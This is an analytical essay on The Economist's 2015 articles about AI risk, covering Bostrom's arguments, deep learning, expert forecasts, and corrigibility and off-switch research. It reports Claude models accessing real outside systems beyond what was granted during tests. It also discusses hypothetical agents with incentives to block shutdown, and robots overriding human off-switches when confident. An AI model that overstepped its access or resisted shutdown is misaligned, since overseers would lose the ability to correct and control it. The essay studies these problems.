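# The Economist's May 2015 verdict on the dangers of artificial intelligence

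## What The Economist published in May 2015

The Economist, a British weekly newspaper of politics and business, put artificial intelligence (AI) on the cover of its 9 May 2015 issue. Several famous scientists and businessmen had recently warned that machines more intelligent than people might one day end human history. The Economist responded in two articles. It granted that AI deserved public scrutiny and would put many people out of work, but considered the fear of machines taking over excessive. It based this view on three claims: the AI of the day had no goals of its own, societies already knew how to govern powerful non-human entities, and readers had more reason to worry about their work than about a takeover.

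The cover line was "Artificial intelligence: The promise and the peril". One of the two articles was a leader, an unsigned editorial that states the newspaper's own opinion. Its print headline was "The dawn of artificial intelligence", and the line above the text was *Powerful computers will reshape humanity's future*. The other article, *Rise of the machines*, was a briefing, which is a long explanatory article. *Rise of the machines* stated its conclusion in its subtitle, "Artificial intelligence scares people—excessively so".

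### The warnings

The earliest warning came from Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees (Lord Rees, a former president of the Royal Society) and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there in November 2012, according to REF 2021, the national assessment of British university research. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The University of Cambridge's announcement listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI as possible sources. In the same announcement, Price explained how a more capable species can do harm without hostility. He said gorillas are dying out because people arrange the environment to suit themselves, in ways that are bad for gorillas.

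Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014. Answering a question from the audience, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) reported his most widely repeated comparison, which likened people who build AI to the man in the story who trusts his pentagram and holy water to control the demon. In a longer extract posted by Rees's centre, CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, Musk also leaned towards regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level".

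Physicist Stephen Hawking's warning followed on 2 December 2014. An interviewer had asked him about the new software in his speech system, which learned how he thought and suggested his next words. Hawking said, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that primitive AI had proved very useful. But he warned that "full" AI would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

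Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also voiced concern in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). A user asked how much of an existential threat would come from machine superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* printed his full reply. Gates said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good "if we manage it well". A few decades later, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. The Economist's briefing would also put the effect on jobs before a machine takeover. Gates, though, did not think the second problem should be ignored just because it was further off, and he said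 he didn't understand why some people were unconcerned.

### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, influenced much of this. His book *Superintelligence* came out on 3 July 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014). The Fiscal Times' *Bill Gates Worried About Rise Machines* (2015) traced the concerns that Musk raised and Gates endorsed to Bostrom's work.

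Bostrom had already published the core of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, so a machine might apply the same skill to curing diseases or to calculating the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps. A machine that calculates pi will reach more digits if it keeps running, if nobody rewrites its goal, and if it has more computers and more energy. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off or altering it, and to take resources on which people depend. Together, the theses imply that a very capable machine with a harmless-sounding goal could destroy humanity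 while pursuing it. The machine need not be malicious or conscious. Vinding, in *Consciousness*, quotes an earlier definition in which Bostrom expressly leaves open whether a superintelligence has any experiences.

Bostrom gave a popular version in The Week's *Rise of the machines*, an unrelated article with the same headline as the briefing. An AI whose only goal is to make paper clips might work out that it should eliminate people, since only people could switch it off.

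Bostrom acknowledged that the theses leave much open. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they want. Expansion might take too many resources for a machine surrounded by rivals of similar power. Such a machine might even treat people well while that served its goal, though Bostrom considers this a poor guarantee because its conduct would change once its situation did. The book's argument for catastrophe also requires machine intelligence to rise so fast that one project could outrun all the others. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the conclusion with suitable caution, saying that an explosion of machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that extinction is a plausible default outcome of such an explosion.

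That further step drew the most informed criticism. Brundage (2015) collected some of it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a journal review of the book. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that spending more on a technology speeds its progress, and found surprisingly little. Brundage accepted that the matter was unsettled, but he thought Bostrom had demolished the view that people could keep ignoring the risk. He also complained about press articles that rebutted Musk and Gates by listing the limits of existing AI. Bostrom allowed that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but argued that keeping them safe would be hard enough to justify starting the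 research early.

Neither of The Economist's articles sets out this argument. Both mention Musk. Only the briefing names Bostrom and Rees, and it gives Bostrom one sentence, which says that he ranks advanced AI with giant asteroid strikes and all-out nuclear war. Hawking and Gates appear only in the leader, which describes their fear of autonomous machines with superhuman abilities and interests that conflict with humanity's, but omits Bostrom's main contribution, an explanation of why those interests would conflict.

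### Deep learning, as the briefing explained it

The briefing was much stronger on the technology. It devoted most of its length to deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data. The Economist started by explaining why computers, which quickly do calculations that people find hard, struggled for decades with tasks that people find trivial, such as recognising a face. People do hard sums by following explicit rules, which a programmer can turn into code, but nobody has such rules for recognising faces. Potter Stewart, an American Supreme Court judge, had the same difficulty in 1964, when he gave up trying to define pornography and wrote that he knew it when he saw it. Machine learning avoids the problem by deriving the rules statistically from examples.

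A neural network is a program built from simple units that crudely imitate brain cells. Early networks had dozens or hundreds of units, usually in a single layer. By 2015, chips designed for video-game graphics allowed firms such as Google to simulate billions of units in stacked layers. In a network that processes pictures of faces, the lowest layer registers the brightness and colour of individual pixels. The next layer combines these into edges and shadows, and the one after that combines those into eyes, lips and ears, which the network then assembles into a face.

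The network learns the rule from thousands of images that people have labelled "face" or "not face". The images are its inputs and the labels are the outputs it should produce. At every layer, the computer searches for features that go with the right label. Once it can sort the training images reliably, its makers test it on new ones to see whether the rule still works. The Economist's main example was DeepFace, an algorithm that Facebook unveiled in 2014. It recognised individual faces about 97% of the time, even when they were partly hidden or poorly lit, which matched human performance.

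The briefing also covered attempts to train systems without human labels, which are in limited supply. In 2012 a Google team led by Andrew Ng ran a system on millions of unlabelled images from YouTube, and it formed categories for human faces and cats. Engineers could also combine systems, as Microsoft had done to demonstrate live spoken translation from English to German. One program turned speech into English text, a second translated the text, and a third spoke the German.

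All of these systems were narrow. In the leader, The Economist denied that computers yet had anything approaching general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and reason across many kinds of task, as people do. It also described general intelligence as the sort that "has interests and autonomy". That wording ties broad ability to having wants of one's own, which Bostrom deliberately keeps separate in his definition.

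### The leader

The leader opens with Hawking, Musk and Gates and declines to wave them away. Given who was speaking, and how much big firms were investing, The Economist thought that dismissing the fears as science fiction "seems like self-deception". The question was "how to worry wisely". (Its two subheadings split a line from *The Tempest*, in which Caliban tells his masters that they taught him language and his profit is that he can curse.)

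The leader's case for worrying wisely began with what computers could do, including deep learning and DeepFace. It then turned to the benefits, reporting that the best chess players in the world were teams of people and programs, which the grandmaster Garry Kasparov called "centaurs". Similar partnerships, it said, would help doctors spot cancers and researchers find hypotheses. The leader also warned of two near-term harms. Security agencies, in democracies as well as autocracies, would be able to monitor billions of conversations and pick any citizen out of a crowd, and large numbers of white-collar workers would lose their jobs, even if the new wealth eventually created other work.

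The leader then turned to the machines that Hawking had in mind. It said they were "still a very long way off" and might never be possible. It was also unclear who would pay for them, since a car that drives itself is useful but few owners want one with its own ideas about where to go. The Economist still thought prudent societies should plan for such machines. It argued that they would find this easier than they expected, because they had long lived with bureaucracies, markets and armies, which also have superhuman capacities and interests of their own. It drew on that comparison to propose public scrutiny of AI systems and an off-switch. The closing paragraph warned against letting the perils obscure the benefits.

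### The briefing, and where the two articles part

The briefing opened with Musk alone, as an optimist about every technology but this one, and contrasted his fears, and those of Bostrom and Rees, with the mood inside the industry. Google was rumoured to have paid $400m for DeepMind, a London start-up, and Facebook and Baidu, a Chinese internet company, were hiring star academics to run their laboratories. After a long explanation of deep learning, The Economist asked whether any of it justified existential worries. It conceded to the "doom-mongers" that a machine that does what a brain does must be possible in principle, because neuroscience has found nothing in the brain beyond ordinary matter obeying ordinary laws. But it treated building one as a different matter, citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who blamed a confusion about the word "intelligence", and the ease with which researchers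 could fool image classifiers with pictures that look to people like television static.

The rest of the briefing concerns work. Cheap automatic translation would hurt interpreters but benefit everyone else. The business magazine Forbes already used software from a firm called Narrative Science to write basic financial stories. The briefing prefers to compare AI with paper, the abacus and the printing press, which all extended people's mental powers, though the printing press also put scribes out of business. It ends by advising readers to set aside the prospect of a machine takeover for now and first find out whether a computer is about to do their jobs.

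The two articles agree that thinking machines are remote and that disruption at work is near, but they differ in substance as well as tone. The briefing says that a machine equal to the brain is possible in principle, while the leader suggests that it may never be. Yet only the leader recommends that societies prepare for such machines. The leader also treats surveillance as a grave danger, whereas the briefing mentions border controls, policemen and spies mainly as customers for the technology. The two recommendations are partly compatible, since a private reader may reasonably leave alone a problem that governments should plan for, but the briefing does not call on anyone to do the planning.

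Early readers disagreed about the conclusion. In a blog post written within days, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Korbonits (2015) quoted the subtitle about excessive fear and agreed with it. The writer Calum Chace, in *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*, called the explanation of deep learning outstanding. He was less impressed by the argument that followed, that nobody need worry about superintelligence because today's computers have neither volition nor awareness.

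## The argument that AI had no goals and its builders were not worried

The Economist's case against fearing a takeover was largely about timing. The Economist ended the briefing by allowing that AI could transform the world, "though not—at least, not yet" for the reasons Musk and Rees gave. Together, the two articles reach that verdict in four steps:

1. The brain is a physical machine, so an artificial equivalent is possible in principle.
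2. Existing AI matches patterns by brute force and has no more goals than a spreadsheet.
3. Nobody yet understands what a mind is or how to make one, so a machine with general intelligence and interests of its own is very far off.
4. Such a machine would be hard to sell, so firms have little reason to build it.

The briefing added that industry insiders were "not, by and large, fretting" about their creations surpassing them. Bostrom and Musk would accept the point about brains, but the rest is in dispute.

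### Brooks on performance and competence

The briefing makes the spreadsheet comparison straight after citing Rodney Brooks, who had made a similar argument six months earlier in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Deep learning, he wrote, lets a machine tell cats from other things, or predict from a sensor reading that a part of a jet engine is about to fail, but does not give it "intent" or any overarching goals. Brooks thought the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his previous company, perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world. It finds its way around rearranged furniture and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects dirt in its suction. But it treats a person like any other obstacle and has no notion that houses exist. Brooks thought it would probably take centuries to build a machine able to outwit people. With spectacular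 luck, he wrote, the next 30 years might bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard".

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, described the confusion over the word "intelligence" that the briefing mentions. People see a machine perform one task and assume it knows everything a person who could do that task would know. A program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy might also label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby, and it would be useless for telling a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. Brooks compared expecting runaway AI from such programs to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting a warp drive.

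Brooks's distinction is sound, and it explains why readers could learn little about general intelligence from DeepFace's 97%. His timescale is weaker. In the Robohub essay he cites a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts and laymen alike tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. He concludes that nobody knows, but in that case nobody knew that it would take centuries either. He was also arguing against a malevolent machine, one that intends harm, whereas Bostrom's machine does harm in pursuit of some other goal. Only Brooks's further requirement, that the machine understand people well enough to outwit them, counts against Bostrom's version.

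An image classifier was also a convenient example. Both of The Economist's articles mention programs that had learned to play video games. Such programs try moves and learn to repeat the ones that raise the score. They have no desires, but they have a goal in the thin sense that Bostrom's argument uses.

### The images that fooled the networks

The briefing's main evidence that AI was nothing like a mind was how easily it could be spoofed. Its "optical illusions" come from an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), described in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which used two trained networks. One was trained on 1.3 million pictures from the ImageNet collection to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and the other recognized handwritten digits.

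They then used artificial evolution to produce pictures. A program altered an image at random and showed it to the network, which gave a confidence score for each class. If the altered image scored higher for some class than any earlier image, it replaced the previous best for that class and could itself be altered. In one version, each pixel varied independently, which gave pictures like television static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which gave symmetrical and repeating patterns. The second method had previously produced pictures that people recognise, and the researchers hoped it would do so again, but it produced meaningless images that the networks classified with high confidence.

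| Network | Kind of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

So The Economist was right that networks could confidently mistake static for real objects, but this was rare in networks trained on photographs. Static reached 99% confidence in only 45 of the 1,000 classes. The patterns did much better, often because they contained a feature of the real object. The "baseball", for instance, had red stitching on a white background.

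Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this happened because their networks learned only to tell classes apart. The networks estimated p(y|X), the probability of a label given an image, but not p(X), the probability of such an image occurring. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, but the network divides the whole space among its classes. An image can therefore be deep inside the region for baseballs but far from any photograph of one. A system that also estimated p(X) might report lower confidence in such cases, but in 2014 nobody could make one work well on images as complex as ImageNet's.

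The researchers also tried to make the networks harder to fool by retraining them with the fooling images as an extra class. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help the digit network, but a single round cut the photograph network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%.

The experiment supports the briefing's narrower point, that a network can classify photographs accurately without grasping what the objects are. It is poor evidence about future machines, because the weakness varied with the training data and shrank in one network after retraining. The experiment also did not test anything to do with goals. The researchers warned that someone might use such images to deceive a face-recognition camera or a driverless car. The Economist found the same result reassuring, although a machine that is confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions can be dangerous without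 any goals.

### Chace's reply

Chace was unimpressed by the argument from the limits of today's computers. He objected in a few lines without explaining his reasoning, but his objection is logically sound. Computers' lack of goals would justify ignoring the threat only if goals would take a long time to build in and people could safely wait until someone had started.

The Economist's argument has some merit. It gave its advice "for now", and if nobody knows how to give AI a capacity it lacks, that is some evidence that the capacity is far off. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, compared expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world with expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own.

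But experts are bad at judging how far off a technology is. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, often recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The analogy slightly overstates the worriers' case, because Szilárd had only an idea, and the first reactor took nine more years. But nine years is still too short if the safety research takes longer. Chace's objection therefore succeeds against the briefing, which told readers to ignore the threat, but is weaker against the leader, which told societies to plan.

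### What researchers thought in 2015

Some insiders were as relaxed as the briefing claimed. Andrew Ng, who features prominently in it, told an interviewer that he saw no path for the software his colleagues wrote "to turn evil", a remark Korbonits quotes. Others had said the opposite for years. Scott Alexander collected them in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which he posted on his blog Slate Star Codex later in May 2015 in response to several articles which claimed that real experts did not worry.

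His list includes Russell; Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. According to Slate Star Codex, DeepMind's founders had agreed to sell the company to Google only if an AI ethics board was set up. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and expected many people to deny it had arrived. He thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that.

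Alexander chose the people on his list for their opinions, so it cannot show how common those opinions were. The list is also mixed, since it includes Hans Moravec, a roboticist who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. But Alexander does show that the sceptics and the worried researchers disagreed about little. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and perhaps the most vocal sceptic, considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant but still wanted people to design precautions. Alexander concluded that the two sides disagreed mainly about when to start preparing.

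An open letter from January 2015 supports the same conclusion. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among its early signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signatories asked for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. They also described the field's work over the previous 20 years as building "intelligent agents", which, unlike a spreadsheet, perceive and act.

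LeCun, all three founders of DeepMind and Chris Bishop of Microsoft signed the letter. The briefing quotes Bishop, but only on the use of neural networks to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Korbonits had noticed Bishop's name on the list by 12 May, three days after the date on the magazine's cover. The letter was so mild that signing it does not prove anyone was worried, but the signatures do show that several of the people and firms in the briefing thought the subject needed work, which The Economist left out.

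For dates, Alexander relied on a poll by Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, Vincent Müller, later published in full as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups of experts when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The combined median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only 31% of those approached replied, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, and the rate was highest, at 65%, in the group already interested in general intelligence, so people who took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. In 2013, 2040 was 27 years away, just beyond the 15 to 25 years that, as Brooks had noted, such predictions tended to give.

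The poll is weak evidence that human-level AI would arrive by 2040, but it is better evidence against the leader's "very long way off", at least as a description of what experts believed. A year after The Economist's articles, researchers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a 5% chance to outcomes about as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts cautioned that this might only reflect people's difficulty with small probabilities.

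### What they thought in 2026

By September 2026 some of the most senior insiders were worrying in public. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Two days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

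These are prominent individuals, not a representative sample, and their employers profit from a reputation for building powerful machines. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. That is a good reason to doubt that the companies want regulation, but it does little to explain Coxon, who gave up his job. The briefing's sentence about insiders would need amending today.

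A broader panel gave more distant dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047.

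The two polls asked about different milestones, so the later date does not necessarily mean a ten-year delay. Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that could do most professions as well as a typical worker. The 2026 panel was asked about a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Physical work was excluded. A forecaster could think the older milestone very near and still answer 2050 to the newer question.

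The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's results. Its median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research group METR had measured one model at 3.1 hours.

### The argument against the AI of 2026

In 2015 The Economist called AI's abilities "narrow and specific". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made large gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work at once, and OpenAI's leaders spoke of the arrival of general intelligence. Days later the company announced that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, although Pachocki had just written that OpenAI was not prioritizing mathematics. The dispute that followed fits Legg's forecast from around 2011 fairly well,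 including his prediction that some people would not accept it.

Much of this came from the brute force that the leader had held against AI. Pachocki credits rising computing power above all, and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. Brooks had doubted that more computation would "magically" produce machines that understand the world, and he was right that something had to be added to the classifiers of 2014. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers saw that they could scale up the training of models that reason at length. They rewarded those models for reaching a set result, which produces systems that pursue goals.

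AI agents are not yet independent workers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. Brooks still maintains that a technology needs decades to reshape the world's economy. He may be right, but his argument is about how fast people adopt AI, and it no longer supports the claim that the machines themselves are far off.

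The commercial argument has held up worst. The leader assumed that general intelligence brings interests and autonomy with it, and asked who would buy a car with its own ideas about where to go. Buyers turned out to want general intelligence and a good deal of autonomy, as long as they set the goal. Companies now offer millions of people agents that take a task and choose the steps themselves. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) predicted that once general AI was feasible, every large organisation would have to use it or risk extinction, and that its motives would at first be those of its owners. Pachocki gives the same competitive reason for OpenAI's work on AI that improves itself, which he believes is the only way to stay at the frontier.

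A goal that a user delegates differs from an interest of the machine's own, which is an aim that nobody assigned and that persists across tasks. The best evidence on which of the two drives today's models comes from Anthropic (2026), which examined four incidents where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

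Anthropic found that the models explained away signs that the systems were real and kept working on the exercise when doing so could cause harm. In the most serious case, researchers reran the model with clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

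On this evidence, The Economist is still right that AI has no interests of its own, though the instruments are imperfect. Anthropic first took the models' written reasoning at face value and later withdrew its conclusion about what they believed. But AI's lack of interests is no longer the reassurance that The Economist took it to be. Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that takes whatever steps serve the goal it is given. The car in the leader's example could go where its owner tells it and still do damage on the way. Here, models obtained access that nobody had granted them, for the sake of a test exercise. Alexander made this point in 2015, when he replied to an expert's assurance that smart computers "won't create their own goals" by saying that this was exactly the problem.

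Pachocki separates two questions that the 2015 articles treated as one. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, and value alignment is whether it follows decent principles when instructions are unclear or the situation is strange. The models in Anthropic's tests did well on goal alignment and badly on value alignment. Pachocki also expects that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives", particularly those that people train for malicious purposes and that then go further than their operators intended. Anthropic's incidents do not support this forecast. If it comes true, though, the lack of a market for machines with their own interests will not prevent them, because nobody will have built them on purpose.

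## The comparison with bureaucracies, markets and armies, and the off-switch

The leader's most original claim was that people could restrain a machine that might do damage while pursuing a goal someone gave it. People had long been creating "autonomous entities with superhuman capacities and unaligned interests", namely government bureaucracies, markets and armies. Each can do things that unorganised individuals cannot, and each can do great harm without laws and just institutions. So civilians oversee armies, regulators watch markets, and bureaucracies have to be transparent and accountable. The Economist concluded that AI systems should likewise be open to scrutiny. It added that there must also be an off-switch, meaning any way for people to stop an AI system while it is running, because designers cannot foresee every circumstance. It thought these constraints need not compromise progress,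 and that the parallels "should comfort the fearful".

Some early readers were not reassured. Chace called the claim "outlandish", without saying why. *AI regulation* (2015), a blog post from 13 May, called the leader silly because it did not try to describe possible regulatory structures or how anyone would enforce them. That is a fair complaint, though a short editorial has little room for such detail. Afflictor's *AI Is Already Powerful Enough To Make A Dramatic Difference* raised a more damaging doubt, noting in half a sentence that bureaucracies, markets and armies are themselves sometimes uncontrollable. Armies have overthrown their own governments, and regulators failed to prevent a financial crisis seven years before the leader appeared.

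### How far the analogy holds

The comparison has respectable support. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes minds that are superhuman in speed, minds that are superhuman in quality, and collectives that outperform individuals by combining many smaller intellects. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says companies come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing group. In Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an optimist about thinking machines made the same comparison, calling corporations sociopaths that had done great damage but also been a great force for good.

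The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang later drew the opposite lesson from it, that the real danger was runaway capitalism, not AI. Alexander disliked Chiang's article but accepted the likeness. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he wrote that capitalism optimises for money as relentlessly as evolution does for reproductive fitness, and he classed both corporations and future superintelligences as "non-human optimizers".

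The Economist was right that powerful entities with aims of their own are nothing new, but this is reassuring only if whatever restrains organisations would also restrain machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, doubts this in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He first compares their abilities. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the work divides into parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its strongest employee play. A company also cannot think faster by hiring more people.

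Yudkowsky's points about what restrains companies matter more here. Tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards the outside world, but their employees would balk at a plan that killed them too. The law can punish a chief executive personally for a crime that would mostly benefit the company. Every company also has to deal with rivals, governments and trading partners whose staff are as clever as its own and think at the same speed. An AI system has no employees who might refuse. It can act faster than people can react, and with more computers it can run more copies of itself, which cooperate perfectly.

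Yudkowsky compares companies with an extreme case, a paper-clip maximiser that may have pulled far ahead of every other AI project. Hanson and others dispute that such a lead is plausible, and without it an AI would face rivals of similar power, as a company does. But speed and copying are ordinary properties of software. An AI's lack of employees is also a serious problem for The Economist's editorial, because the controls it lists work largely through individuals. Civilian oversight of an army depends on soldiers who obey civilians, and a bureaucracy is accountable partly because its officials can lose their jobs.

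In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, worked out the analogy more fully than the leader had space to do. Engineers usually test a machine thoroughly and then accept it. Danzig would treat an evolving machine more like a junior official, whom superiors keep on probation, supervise, audit, and then promote or remove. This is better than a general call for scrutiny because it sets out who should check what and when.

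It also comes with warnings that the leader omitted. Societies took centuries to develop their controls on bureaucracies and markets, and Danzig expects AI to leave much less time. Those controls also tended to follow failures, so he reads the history as a sign that AI too will bring crisis before regulation. His most immediate concern is how bureaucracies and markets will use AI. The leader gave an example of such use, a security agency that can pick any citizen out of a crowd, but did not note that AI was strengthening one of the institutions it had cited as something societies have learned to restrain.

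### Why an off-switch is a research problem

The leader mentioned the off-switch in one sentence. Seven months earlier, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) had announced a study of why such a switch might not work. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, start from much the same premise as The Economist, that programmers are unlikely to specify a complex goal perfectly at the first attempt. They agree that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. The difficulty begins with a machine capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking its operators out of pressing it, or building other machines that have no button.

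Their word for a system that accepts correction from its makers, even though almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running, is "corrigible". To make the problem manageable, they study an agent that maximises a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. A satisfactory formula would have to meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
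3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

The obvious design for an off-switch scores the agent on its normal work until someone presses the button, and on shutting down after that. If the score for shutting down is too low, the agent has reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent has reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its operators.

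A technique called utility indifference tries to balance the two. Let U_N be the score for normal work, U_S the score for shutting down, and a the agent's first action. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E stands for expected value. The correction adds the score the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected score is then the same with or without a press, so the agent will not give up any score merely to change the chance of a press, and it also shuts down when told to.

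But this agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two failures. First, if it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery respond to the button, so the design fails the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues show the second failure with a coin toss. The agent scores 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from watching is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after tails, so the agent calculates that the arm doubles its expected score. An agent like this might gamble wildly and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

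They also did not think that adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button would help, since the agent would still have reason to look for a trick that the penalties did not cover. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster design that burns bread. They ended by calling the problem "wide-open", and Nayebi (2026) still takes their five requirements as a starting point.

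### The Off-Switch Game

Stuart Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016). They imagine a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. She cannot write down everything she values, but she can usually tell whether a given action is good for her, so the robot can learn from her decision.

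Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who never errs, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off-switch alone, even if nobody programmed it to value obedience.

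But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, she allows a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. Deferring to her is then worth 6(1 − p) − 4p, or 6 − 10p, which is better than acting at once only if p is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1, so the robot would do better to act without asking her.

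The robot's confidence matters just as much. With the same stakes, deferring pays only while the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
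| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a person who never makes mistakes, and loses by deferring to anyone who does. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch. But a robot that is wrong, yet 99% sure it is right, would also override an adult who errs 2% of the time, and people most need an off-switch when a machine is confident and mistaken.

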